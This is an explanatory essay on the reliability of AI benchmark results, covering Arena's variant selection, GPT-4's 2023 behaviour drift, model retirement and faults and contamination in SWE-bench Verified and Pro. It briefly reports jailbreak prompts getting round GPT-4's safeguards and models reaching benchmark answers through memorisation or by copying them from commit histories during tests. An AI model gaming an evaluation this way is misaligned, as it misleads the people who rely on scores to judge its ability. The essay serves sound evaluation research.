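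They also found that 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one setting from a short list needed to repeat the run. Developers' own reports were the least complete. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Readers of the database lack these settings, but developers may have disclosed somewhat more than the figures suggest. A contributor who copies a score from a leaderboard may miss a temperature printed in a paper.

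Independent checks are just as scarce, with only one party reporting a score for 98.2% of the pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold does not adjust for test size, so some of these disagreements on short benchmarks will be due to chance.

### What pooled results can support

A shared database saves researchers the expense of repeating its runs, which IBM Research estimates at up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs. It also lets researchers study questions that no single leaderboard covers. Batzner and colleagues used it to compare the cost of different scaffolds. With GPT-5.4 on one test of agents, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw reached the same accuracy, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On another test, Claude Code cost less than a rival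 scaffold with both Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, but was more accurate with one model and less accurate with the other. Records of individual answers also let researchers estimate which questions are hard and which benchmarks are close to saturation.

Pooled scores are much weaker evidence of how fast models are improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the data behind Epoch AI's composite index, notes that results from outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. If newer models tend to be run with better scaffolds, the trend will include both improvements. The problem is worse in a database where nearly every score was reported by only one party, because comparing two models often means comparing two evaluators as well. Adding more scores will not remove this bias if set-ups improve along with the models.

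Two perplexity scores may not be comparable, even though they share a name. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. Researchers compute it as e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some count the length in words and others in tokens, the smaller pieces a model reads. Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text. OPT-6.7B scores 10.86 per token. Comparing that with Llama's per-word score would make Llama's lead look like 2.1 points instead of 5.4. The shared format prevents this mistake by recording which measure each score uses.

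Coverage is also uneven. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested AI systems in the database. No database can include runs that their owners keep private, which matters when developers can choose which scores to publish.

### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It is not a benchmark in the strict sense, because its questions are not fixed, but it became one of the best-known rankings of AI models. Its scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength s and estimates the chance of beating model j as

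P(i beats j) = sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

The site converts the strengths to a points scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, leaving ties aside.

In April 2025, users found that the released version of Meta's Llama 4 lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the experimental version that had reached second place on LMArena's ranking. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the operators published more than 2,000 comparisons showing the difference and changed their rules.

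Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presented an audit based on two million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Developers could see the results and publish only the best variant.

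Choosing the best result inflates a score even if the variants are identical. Suppose a developer submits five copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The copies might score 1188, 1195, 1201, 1204 and 1212. Their average is 1200, but the developer publishes 1212. With normally distributed errors, the average inflation grows as follows:

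| Identical copies tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

A rival with one submission and a true score of 1205 would usually rank below the best of the five copies. Picking the best run inflates scores on ordinary benchmarks too. If a model's score varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points too high on average. A reader who had all ten scores could avoid this bias by taking their mean.

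Singh and colleagues tested this on the site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This second gap is near the upper limit of what chance would produce and probably includes a real difference.

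LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the result was ordinary noise. That is true, but ordinary noise is enough to inflate the best score. LMArena's objection to the audit's simulation is stronger, because Singh and colleagues assumed a spread of scores for the simulated variants, and the benefit of choosing the best depends on that spread. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena estimated the effect of chance at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the arithmetic above if each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

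The operators also argued that the inflation fades as new votes arrive. If the copy that scored 1212 had 2,000 votes and then received 2,000 more averaging 1200, its score would fall to about 1206. After 18,000 new votes, it would be about 1201. New votes correct the score only if the released model is the one that was tested, and they do little for a score quoted on launch day. LMArena says any lasting gain must come from a developer finding a better model. Testing variants can help a developer find one that voters prefer, but voters' preferences may not match other kinds of ability.

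### Unequal data and missing opponents

Testing on the site also gives developers data, because a company that serves its own model can see every question sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. LMArena objected that the audit put open models at only 8.8% when their real share was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is over which models count as open, since the audit's figure of about 9% covered only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings the total to 38.6%.

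To see whether the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of it. The version trained without any of the site's data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from the site. The version with 70% of its training mix from the site won 49.9%, but its MMLU score was 65.9%, down from 66.5%, so the gain did not carry over to general knowledge. LMArena pointed out that a language model, not the site's users, had judged these comparisons. The experiment shows that such data can help a model on similar questions, but not how much the model would gain on the live ranking.

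The audit also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, while the official list of retired models included 47. Retirement affects comparisons over time because the questions change. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model retired early keeps a score based largely on English questions, and the Bradley–Terry method treats its old wins and losses as still valid. Singh and colleagues simulated four models facing two types of task, with the second type becoming more common. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the others. If retirements left two groups of models with no comparisons between them, the method could not place both groups on the same scale.

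LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more models. It still promised clearer rules. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site listed all retired models publicly, kept a log of changes to its method and had released its ranking code. If a model was tested before release, the site now labels its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version planned for release.

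Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena still lets developers test several variants, subject to capacity, and withdraw them before release. It sends those results to the developer privately, so readers of the ranking cannot tell how many other versions the developer tried.

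## One name, changing models: ChatGPT in 2023 and four open model lines

A company that launches a model early on Arena must confirm that it is the version planned for release. After release, the company can still change the model behind a name. In early June 2023, developers who requested "gpt-4" from OpenAI got gpt-4-0314, a snapshot from March. OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that from 27 June the same name would point to a new snapshot, gpt-4-0613. Developers could keep using the old model by requesting "gpt-4-0314".

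For a while, then, outsiders could test both snapshots side by side. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same prompts. Their first version, in July, had four tasks, and a revision in October had eight. They set the temperature to 0.1 to keep answers steady and released every prompt and reply. These are the revised results:

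| Task (number of items) | What the score counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number (1,000) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (500) | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Direct answers | 97.6% to 22.1% | 94.3% to 96.7% |
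| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches (7,405) | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | 22.8% to 14.0% |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code accepted exactly as written | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam (340) | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.1% | 54.3% to 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | 24.6% to 27.2% | 10.9% to 14.3% |

The larger changes are well beyond chance. When the researchers gave each GPT-3.5 snapshot the opinion survey twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two snapshots, 27% changed. Many answers can also change while the score stays nearly the same. GPT-3.5 gained 0.4 points on the medical exam, but 27.9% of its answers were different.

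Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguish a model's capability (what it can do given a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and which companies don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper, companies redo it regularly, and it has a large effect on behaviour. An update should therefore change behaviour a lot and capability very little, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that everything in the paper they discuss is consistent with this.

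Their best evidence was the prime-number task. The first version of the study asked about 500 numbers, all of them prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. People quoted this 95.2-point drop widely, and the blogger tercmd responded to it in *GPT-4 Isn’t 95.2% Worse Now*. But on such a test, a model gets full marks by calling every number prime and zero by calling every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had gone from almost always guessing "prime" to almost always guessing "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction.

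The revised paper added 500 composites of its own. Its counts of right and wrong answers give these scores:

| Snapshot | Primes right | Composites right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

GPT-4's June score is what a program would get by always giving the same answer. Its March score probably doesn't reflect real skill either. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this shortcut by using only composites with no factor below 30, and the March model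 did badly on those. A score of 84% is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 could test whether a number is prime, though the model may not have followed any such rule.

Chen and colleagues had a different explanation. Their prompt told the model to think step by step, and in June GPT-4 stopped doing so. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The instruction had raised accuracy by 24.4 points in March but raised it by only 0.1 in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the change but thought the March answers mostly just looked like reasoning, since the model would list the divisors it had to check and then give an answer without dividing by any of them.

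The happy-number task, which the researchers added in the revision, is a better test because guessing helps less. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the step-by-step instruction, but rose slightly without it, from 27.0% to 32.0%. So GPT-4 did worse because it stopped writing out the sums, not because it got worse at answering directly. That fits the view, which Narayanan and Kapoor repeated in an October talk, that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. The direct test would be to find a prompt that made the June model write out its steps again and see whether it scored 80%.

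Narayanan and Kapoor were plainly right about the code task. They complained that the first version of the paper had checked only whether the output ran, not whether the code was correct. The prompt asked for code and nothing else, but in June GPT-4 began to put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window, and the program would not run with those marks. When the revised paper removes the extra text, GPT-4 rises from 52% in March to 70% in June instead of falling by 42 points, and GPT-3.5 rises from 46% to 48%. Even GPT-4's 18-point rise is uncertain, because with 50 problems two separate scores in this range must differ by about 19 points to rule out chance.

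Formatting could make a model look better, too. The study's biggest gain, on the Wikipedia questions, came about partly because the software could not read GPT-4's answers in March. In one example, the model found the right answer but got no credit because it left out a required label. In another test, the researchers asked for "yes or no in squared brackets", and GPT-4's success rate dropped from 99.5% to 0.5% because it had started to capitalise the word.

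These changes mattered to people who had built products on the models. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, told Scientific American for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that a developer comes to trust a certain behaviour, and when it changes the whole application "starts misbehaving". But someone who wants to know whether models are becoming more capable has to read the replies before believing a trend, because a test with a fixed prompt and a fixed rule for extracting answers will record a change in behaviour as a gain or loss of ability.

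### Four open lines, three generations each

The distinction matters less for safety tests, because they are meant to measure behaviour. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions, and the June version answered 5. When the researchers put the same questions inside a well-known "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the number answered fell from 78 in March to 31 in June.

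Fan, Li and colleagues looked for the same problem in open-weight models in *The Moving Target* (July 2026). They tested three generations each of four release lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), 12 models in all, on five "trust" benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers toxic language, and XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests. Each model answered the same 200 items from each benchmark under three prompt templates.

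Their measure of drift is simple. They average a model's score over the three templates, then subtract the previous generation's score:

drift = new score − old score.

Qwen's TruthfulQA scores, for instance, were 42.5%, 51.3% and 24.7%, so its two drifts were +8.8 and −26.6 points. Four model lines, five benchmarks and two steps give 40 drifts. Their average absolute size was 8.0 points.

Some of that drift would appear even if the models never changed. To find out how much, Fan and colleagues pooled the three generations' results on each benchmark and template into one success rate, simulated new scores for every generation at that rate, and recomputed the average drift. Over 5,000 rounds, the average was 2.2 points. A rough calculation shows why. At a success rate of 50%, a score on 200 items has a standard error of 3.5 points. Averaging three templates reduces this to 2.0, and taking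 the difference between two generations raises it to 2.9. The average absolute difference is 0.8 times that, or 2.3 points.

The simulation treats the three templates as independent, although they use the same questions. Even if the second and third templates added no information to the first, the no-drift figure would be about 4.0 points, only half of what the audit observed. So under this set-up, scores changed from one generation to the next by more than chance would explain. Some lines changed much more than others. The paper's scores give an average drift of 11.3 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Mistral.

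Of the 40 steps, 19 (47.5%) were declines, about the share expected from chance alone. The large steps are more informative, and of the 19 steps of more than 6 points in either direction, 15 were gains. The average change over all 40 steps was a gain of 2.3 points, but TruthfulQA was the exception, with an average loss of 3.1 points per step.

### How much of the drift is formatting

It is harder to say what changed in the models. Fan and colleagues stopped every answer at 64 tokens, perhaps 50 words. In their third template, they asked for reasoning before the answer, and the harness recorded the last option letter in the output. A model that reasons briefly will reach its answer within the limit, but a longer response may be cut off during the discussion of option B, and the harness will then record B. Because that B still counts as a readable answer, the reported rate of readable answers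 (98.6% on average) would not reveal the problem.

Suppose that two generations can both correctly answer 60% of the questions. The older one writes short answers and scores 60% under all three templates. The newer one scores 60% under the first two but 25% under the third, because its reasoning gets cut off. Its average would be 48%, which would appear in the audit as a 12-point decline in truthfulness. Newer chat models often write more, so this could have affected several steps. Cutoffs probably can't explain all of Qwen's 26.6-point fall, though. If Qwen had started at about 51% under each of the three templates, losing every answer under one of them would have lowered its average by only 17 points.

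The robustness checks do not settle the matter. Fan and colleagues recomputed the average drift leaving out each benchmark and each release line in turn, and counted unreadable answers as wrong. The results ranged from 6.4 to 9.4 points. They did not report the drift without the third template, which would have been the most useful check here. Outsiders cannot look for truncated answers either, because the team kept only the totals for each test. It has since changed its software to save individual results.

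Other features of the set-up also limit how far the audit's results apply to models in general. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, and the team compressed each one to 4 bits per parameter to save memory, which may have hurt some generations more than others. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard variants, and two of those used labels generated by a simple rule. On CrowS-Pairs, every model scored between 49.5% and 58.3%, about what guessing between two sentences would yield. Some steps also changed the model's size, and one of Yi's compared a 6-billion-parameter and a 9-billion-parameter model that came out at the same time. However, excluding those steps hardly changed the average drift, which was still 7.7 points.

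Fan and colleagues conclude that a trust score applies only to one checkpoint (a particular saved version of a model) and should be measured again after each substantial release. The audit supports this modest conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence that the newer models had become less truthful or less fair.

### Snapshots, pointers and retirement

Names in open release lines usually show which generation a model belongs to, but commercial names often don't. The name "gpt-4" was a pointer that OpenAI could move to a newer snapshot, and "gpt-3.5-turbo" pointed to at least three snapshots at different times. If a study gives only the pointer, readers have to work out from the date which snapshot it used.

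A dated snapshot is supposed to stay the same. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI conceded that new versions might do worse on some tasks and promised not to make changes to a pinned version that affect its output. Outsiders can do little to check that promise. Software between the user and the model can also substitute a different model. According to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, workflows on Make's automation service could still display the name gpt-4-0314 after OpenAI shut that model down in March 2026, while GPT-4.1 handled the requests.

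Companies eventually retire the snapshots too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 13 September 2024 for both GPT-3.5 snapshots in Chen and colleagues' study, 26 March 2026 for the March GPT-4 snapshot and 23 October 2026 for the June one. Researchers can therefore no longer rerun the 2023 comparison through OpenAI's standard service, though the study's published replies and Epoch AI's logs of the June GPT-4 snapshot remain. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires its main models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. The original GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. METR has also lost access to older models in its own trend because companies retired them.

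In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models. One had tested whether adding facts about a program to the prompt helps a model summarise the code. Most of its experiments used code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had retired, so that part "cannot be reproduced". Of the study's three models, only gpt-3.5-turbo was still available, and the study didn't say which snapshot it had used. The team ran the experiment 30 times with a later snapshot, and none of the published scores fell within the range they obtained. The extra facts still helped slightly with Java, but now made the summaries of Python and PHP worse.

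Only five of the 18 studies could be run, and none reproduced fully. Retired models affected at least four. Missing files and incompatible software were more common obstacles, so better record-keeping would have saved more of these studies than keeping the models available. Vague model names also caused problems. One paper reported that "GPT-4" translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages. The reproduction team never got above 56% with gpt-4-0613, and no one can tell whether the original used a different snapshot.

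Medical research has the same problem on a larger scale. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of these uses, the company had already retired the model when the paper appeared or had scheduled it to retire within two years of publication. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The study treats GPT-4o, the second most common model, as having no retirement date, but in October 2026 OpenAI announced that the main GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027, so the 42% figure is already too low. Wolfrath and colleagues used one of these snapshots to find the model names in the abstracts.

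### What open weights solve

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others may need to repeat, and storing a copy of the weights alongside the paper. This solves the problem of retirement. Fan and colleagues could run the first Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, for their 2026 audit, whereas in 2024 OpenAI shut down both GPT-3.5 snapshots that Chen and colleagues had studied. A stored copy also can't change without its owner's knowledge, so if two runs give different results, the researcher can look for the cause in the prompts, settings or serving software.

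But many researchers use open models through a hosting company, which makes them depend on that company much as they would on OpenAI. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight hosted open models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt. Within ten weeks, the host had withdrawn four of them. Anyone with the weights could still run those models, but perhaps not with the same software or compression as the service Sarkar measured. Sarkar also could not verify that the host had been running the models it advertised. Keeping a private copy avoids these problems, but the largest model in the ranking has 675 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary research computer can hold.

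Open weights are also unavailable for most of the models people want to know about. In Wolfrath and colleagues' count, open-weight models made up 12% of the uses, compared with 78% for closed commercial models. For closed models, the most durable thing a researcher can keep is the output. Sarkar had saved 293 raw replies, and after the models disappeared could still recheck the analysis and withdraw an original claim that two families of models were inaccessible. A 60-second time limit in Sarkar's own software was the more likely reason they had seemed so.

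## The working life of a benchmark: SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can become less useful over time, even if researchers save every model and every reply. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was a standard measure of AI coding ability from August 2024 until February 2026. Then OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same.

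### A bug report and a set of hidden tests

The items come from SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each item starts from a reported bug that the project's programmers have already fixed. The model gets the report and a copy of the project from before the fix, and must edit the code to fix the bug. The harness then runs two groups of tests hidden from the model. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. To check that the edit hasn't broken anything else, the harness also runs tests that passed before the edit and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

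One item from SymPy, a mathematics library, is a report that the function kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test calls kernS with the same text and checks the answer, so a correct fix will pass. An item from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, is much less fair. A user reports that one of a function's options has no effect, but the hidden test requires the function to show a warning about that option, in the exact words the project's programmers chose in a discussion the model cannot see.

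OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to judge risk under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks how well models can work on their own. Tests that reject correct code make a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's items. Three developers rated each item, and OpenAI dropped the item if any of the three found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the items for tests that might reject valid fixes and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The review removed 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose the final 500 from the roughly 540 that remained.

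GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks with the best scaffold OpenAI tried, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the review had removed impossible ones. The best score rose about 42 points in the first year, to 74.9% by about August 2025, then only 6 points in the next six months, to 80.9% in February 2026. Better scaffolds probably account for part of the early rise, since GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench had ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

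### What OpenAI found in 2026

To learn whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 items that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these items had serious faults. In 49 items, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In 26, they checked for features missing from the description, and 7 had other problems.

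One faulty item requires a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a new function named get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start. In a SymPy item, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmers fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

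The 59.4% figure applies only to items that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's items, and some of these may have the opposite fault, with tests so lax that they accept a bad fix.

OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one item required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web software involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 items are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

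OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every item. GPT-5 could see the correct fix and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reproduce it, while a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced fixes or details of the descriptions for some items.

The printed examples vary in how convincing they are. GPT-5.2 recalled a fix after seeing part of a bug report, but the report nearly gave the fix away. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the comment was already in the old code, so Claude may have seen the project without seeing the fix. Gemini is the clearest case because it produced details of the bug report and the exact change to the code from an item's ID alone.

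OpenAI did not publish how many items each model could recall, so outsiders cannot work out how much of any score came from memory. The Decoder also suggested a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of OpenAI's rivals, especially open-source models. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model, and the company had warned in 2024 that the internet text used to train models probably included the tasks.

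### How the faults bend a trend line

Faulty items lower the maximum score. If nobody can pass 16.4% of the items without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer without that knowledge scores 83.6%. Faulty items also make gains smaller, because better models can raise their scores only on the sound items.

Contamination raises scores, usually more for newer models. The original fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so older models may also have been trained on some of them. But copies of the items, solutions and discussions accumulate online after a benchmark's release, and only later models can be trained on those.

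A simple model shows how the two faults combine. Let a be the share of sound items that a model can solve by itself, f the share of items that are faulty, and r the share of all items that it passes from memory. If the remembered items are spread evenly over the benchmark, then

score = r + (1 − r)(1 − f)a.

With f at 16.4% and invented values for the rest, four successive models would score as follows:

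| Model | Sound items it can solve | Items it remembers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 50.2% |
| B | 80% | 0% | 66.9% |
| C | 80% | 10% | 70.2% |
| D | 95% | 10% | 81.5% |

The real gain from A to B is 20 points, but the chart shows 16.7. Model C scores 3.3 points higher than B despite being no better at programming. From C to D, the real gain is 15 points and the chart shows 11.3. A reader with only the scores could not tell which of these steps was real progress.

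The best score, 80.9%, was already close to the ceiling of 83.6%, so the flattening after August 2025 is poor evidence that coding ability had stopped improving. The last few points of gain are also poor evidence that it was still improving, because models could have gained them through memorization.

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro as a substitute. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified had only Python. OpenAI had also run its contamination check on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

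OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit had found that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company checked the tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then examined each one by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so both counts may be too low.

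Many faults were familiar, such as tests that required unstated details, but the audit also found tests that would accept an incomplete fix. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Lax tests inflate scores, so some faults in SWE-bench Pro raise its results while others lower them.

The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Lax tests can explain about 30 of the 56 passes, or about 69 of the 105. On the remaining tasks, the model must have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from the surrounding code, or known it already.

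The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. This differs from contamination because the model finds the answer during the test. Evaluators can prevent it by removing later commits from the copy of the project they give the model.

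### The case for an audit trail

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With every score, publishers would explain how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which hidden requirements the tests contain, how the makers checked for leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, publishers would also report the score on that part.

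Suppose two models each solve 400 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 items, for a score of 80%. The first solves 385 of the 418 items that the audit did not find faulty and 15 of the 82 faulty ones. The second solves 370 and 30. On the 418 items, they score 92.1% and 88.5%, and the second model's success on faulty items is a reason to suspect that it memorized solutions. Anyone who has stored results for each item and knows which items are faulty could do this calculation without running the models again. OpenAI published its developers' ratings of every item in 2024 but, as Ganhotra points out, did not publish the item-by-item findings of either 2026 audit.

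Removing the faulty items introduces another bias. It raises almost every score, because OpenAI looked for faults mainly in items that models failed. An audit that also sampled items that models passed would catch tests that accept wrong solutions and give a fairer result.

Ganhotra argues that developers already know about the problem. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 carried a similar footnote. Both companies still published the scores, along with results on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot check, such as GPT-5.5's 73.1% on OpenAI's "Expert-SWE". Ganhotra would apply the same rule to the internal results.

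Audits take a lot of skilled labour. The 2024 review needed three ratings for each of 1,699 items, or about 5,100 ratings. The February 2026 audit needed at least 828, and the engineers' part of the SWE-bench Pro audit needed 1,430. AI agents can now do some of this work. On SWE-bench Pro, the agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, but "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any task the agents examined. Agents can therefore help find suspicious items with less human labour, as long as people check the results.

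Publishing a full audit trail would also reveal everything the hidden tests require, and future models could learn to pass them from it. Benchmark makers could instead publish which items are faulty and keep the details private while the benchmark is in use, though readers would then have to trust their judgement on each item. Even this partial list would let readers compute a second score without the faulty items, so it seems well worth publishing for any benchmark that companies quote when they launch a model.

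### How long other benchmarks last

SWE-bench Verified's short life was fairly typical. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and only two were older than 2023. Companies also tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it, so the public record often ends as scores approach the top.

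A threshold of 80% is a crude measure, because models can still differ a great deal above it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead asked whether a benchmark could still separate the best models. Their study of 60 text benchmarks, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compares the highest score on each, s₁, with the fifth highest, s₅. They divide the gap by its estimated standard error and convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

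R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and saturation = e^(−R²).

If the top five models have nearly the same score, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues put the standard error of this 1-point gap at 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. They count a benchmark as highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

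That count depends heavily on how the researchers accounted for benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items, which treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 problems. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would fall to 0.14, which they classify as low. When they used the full number of items for every benchmark, the order stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

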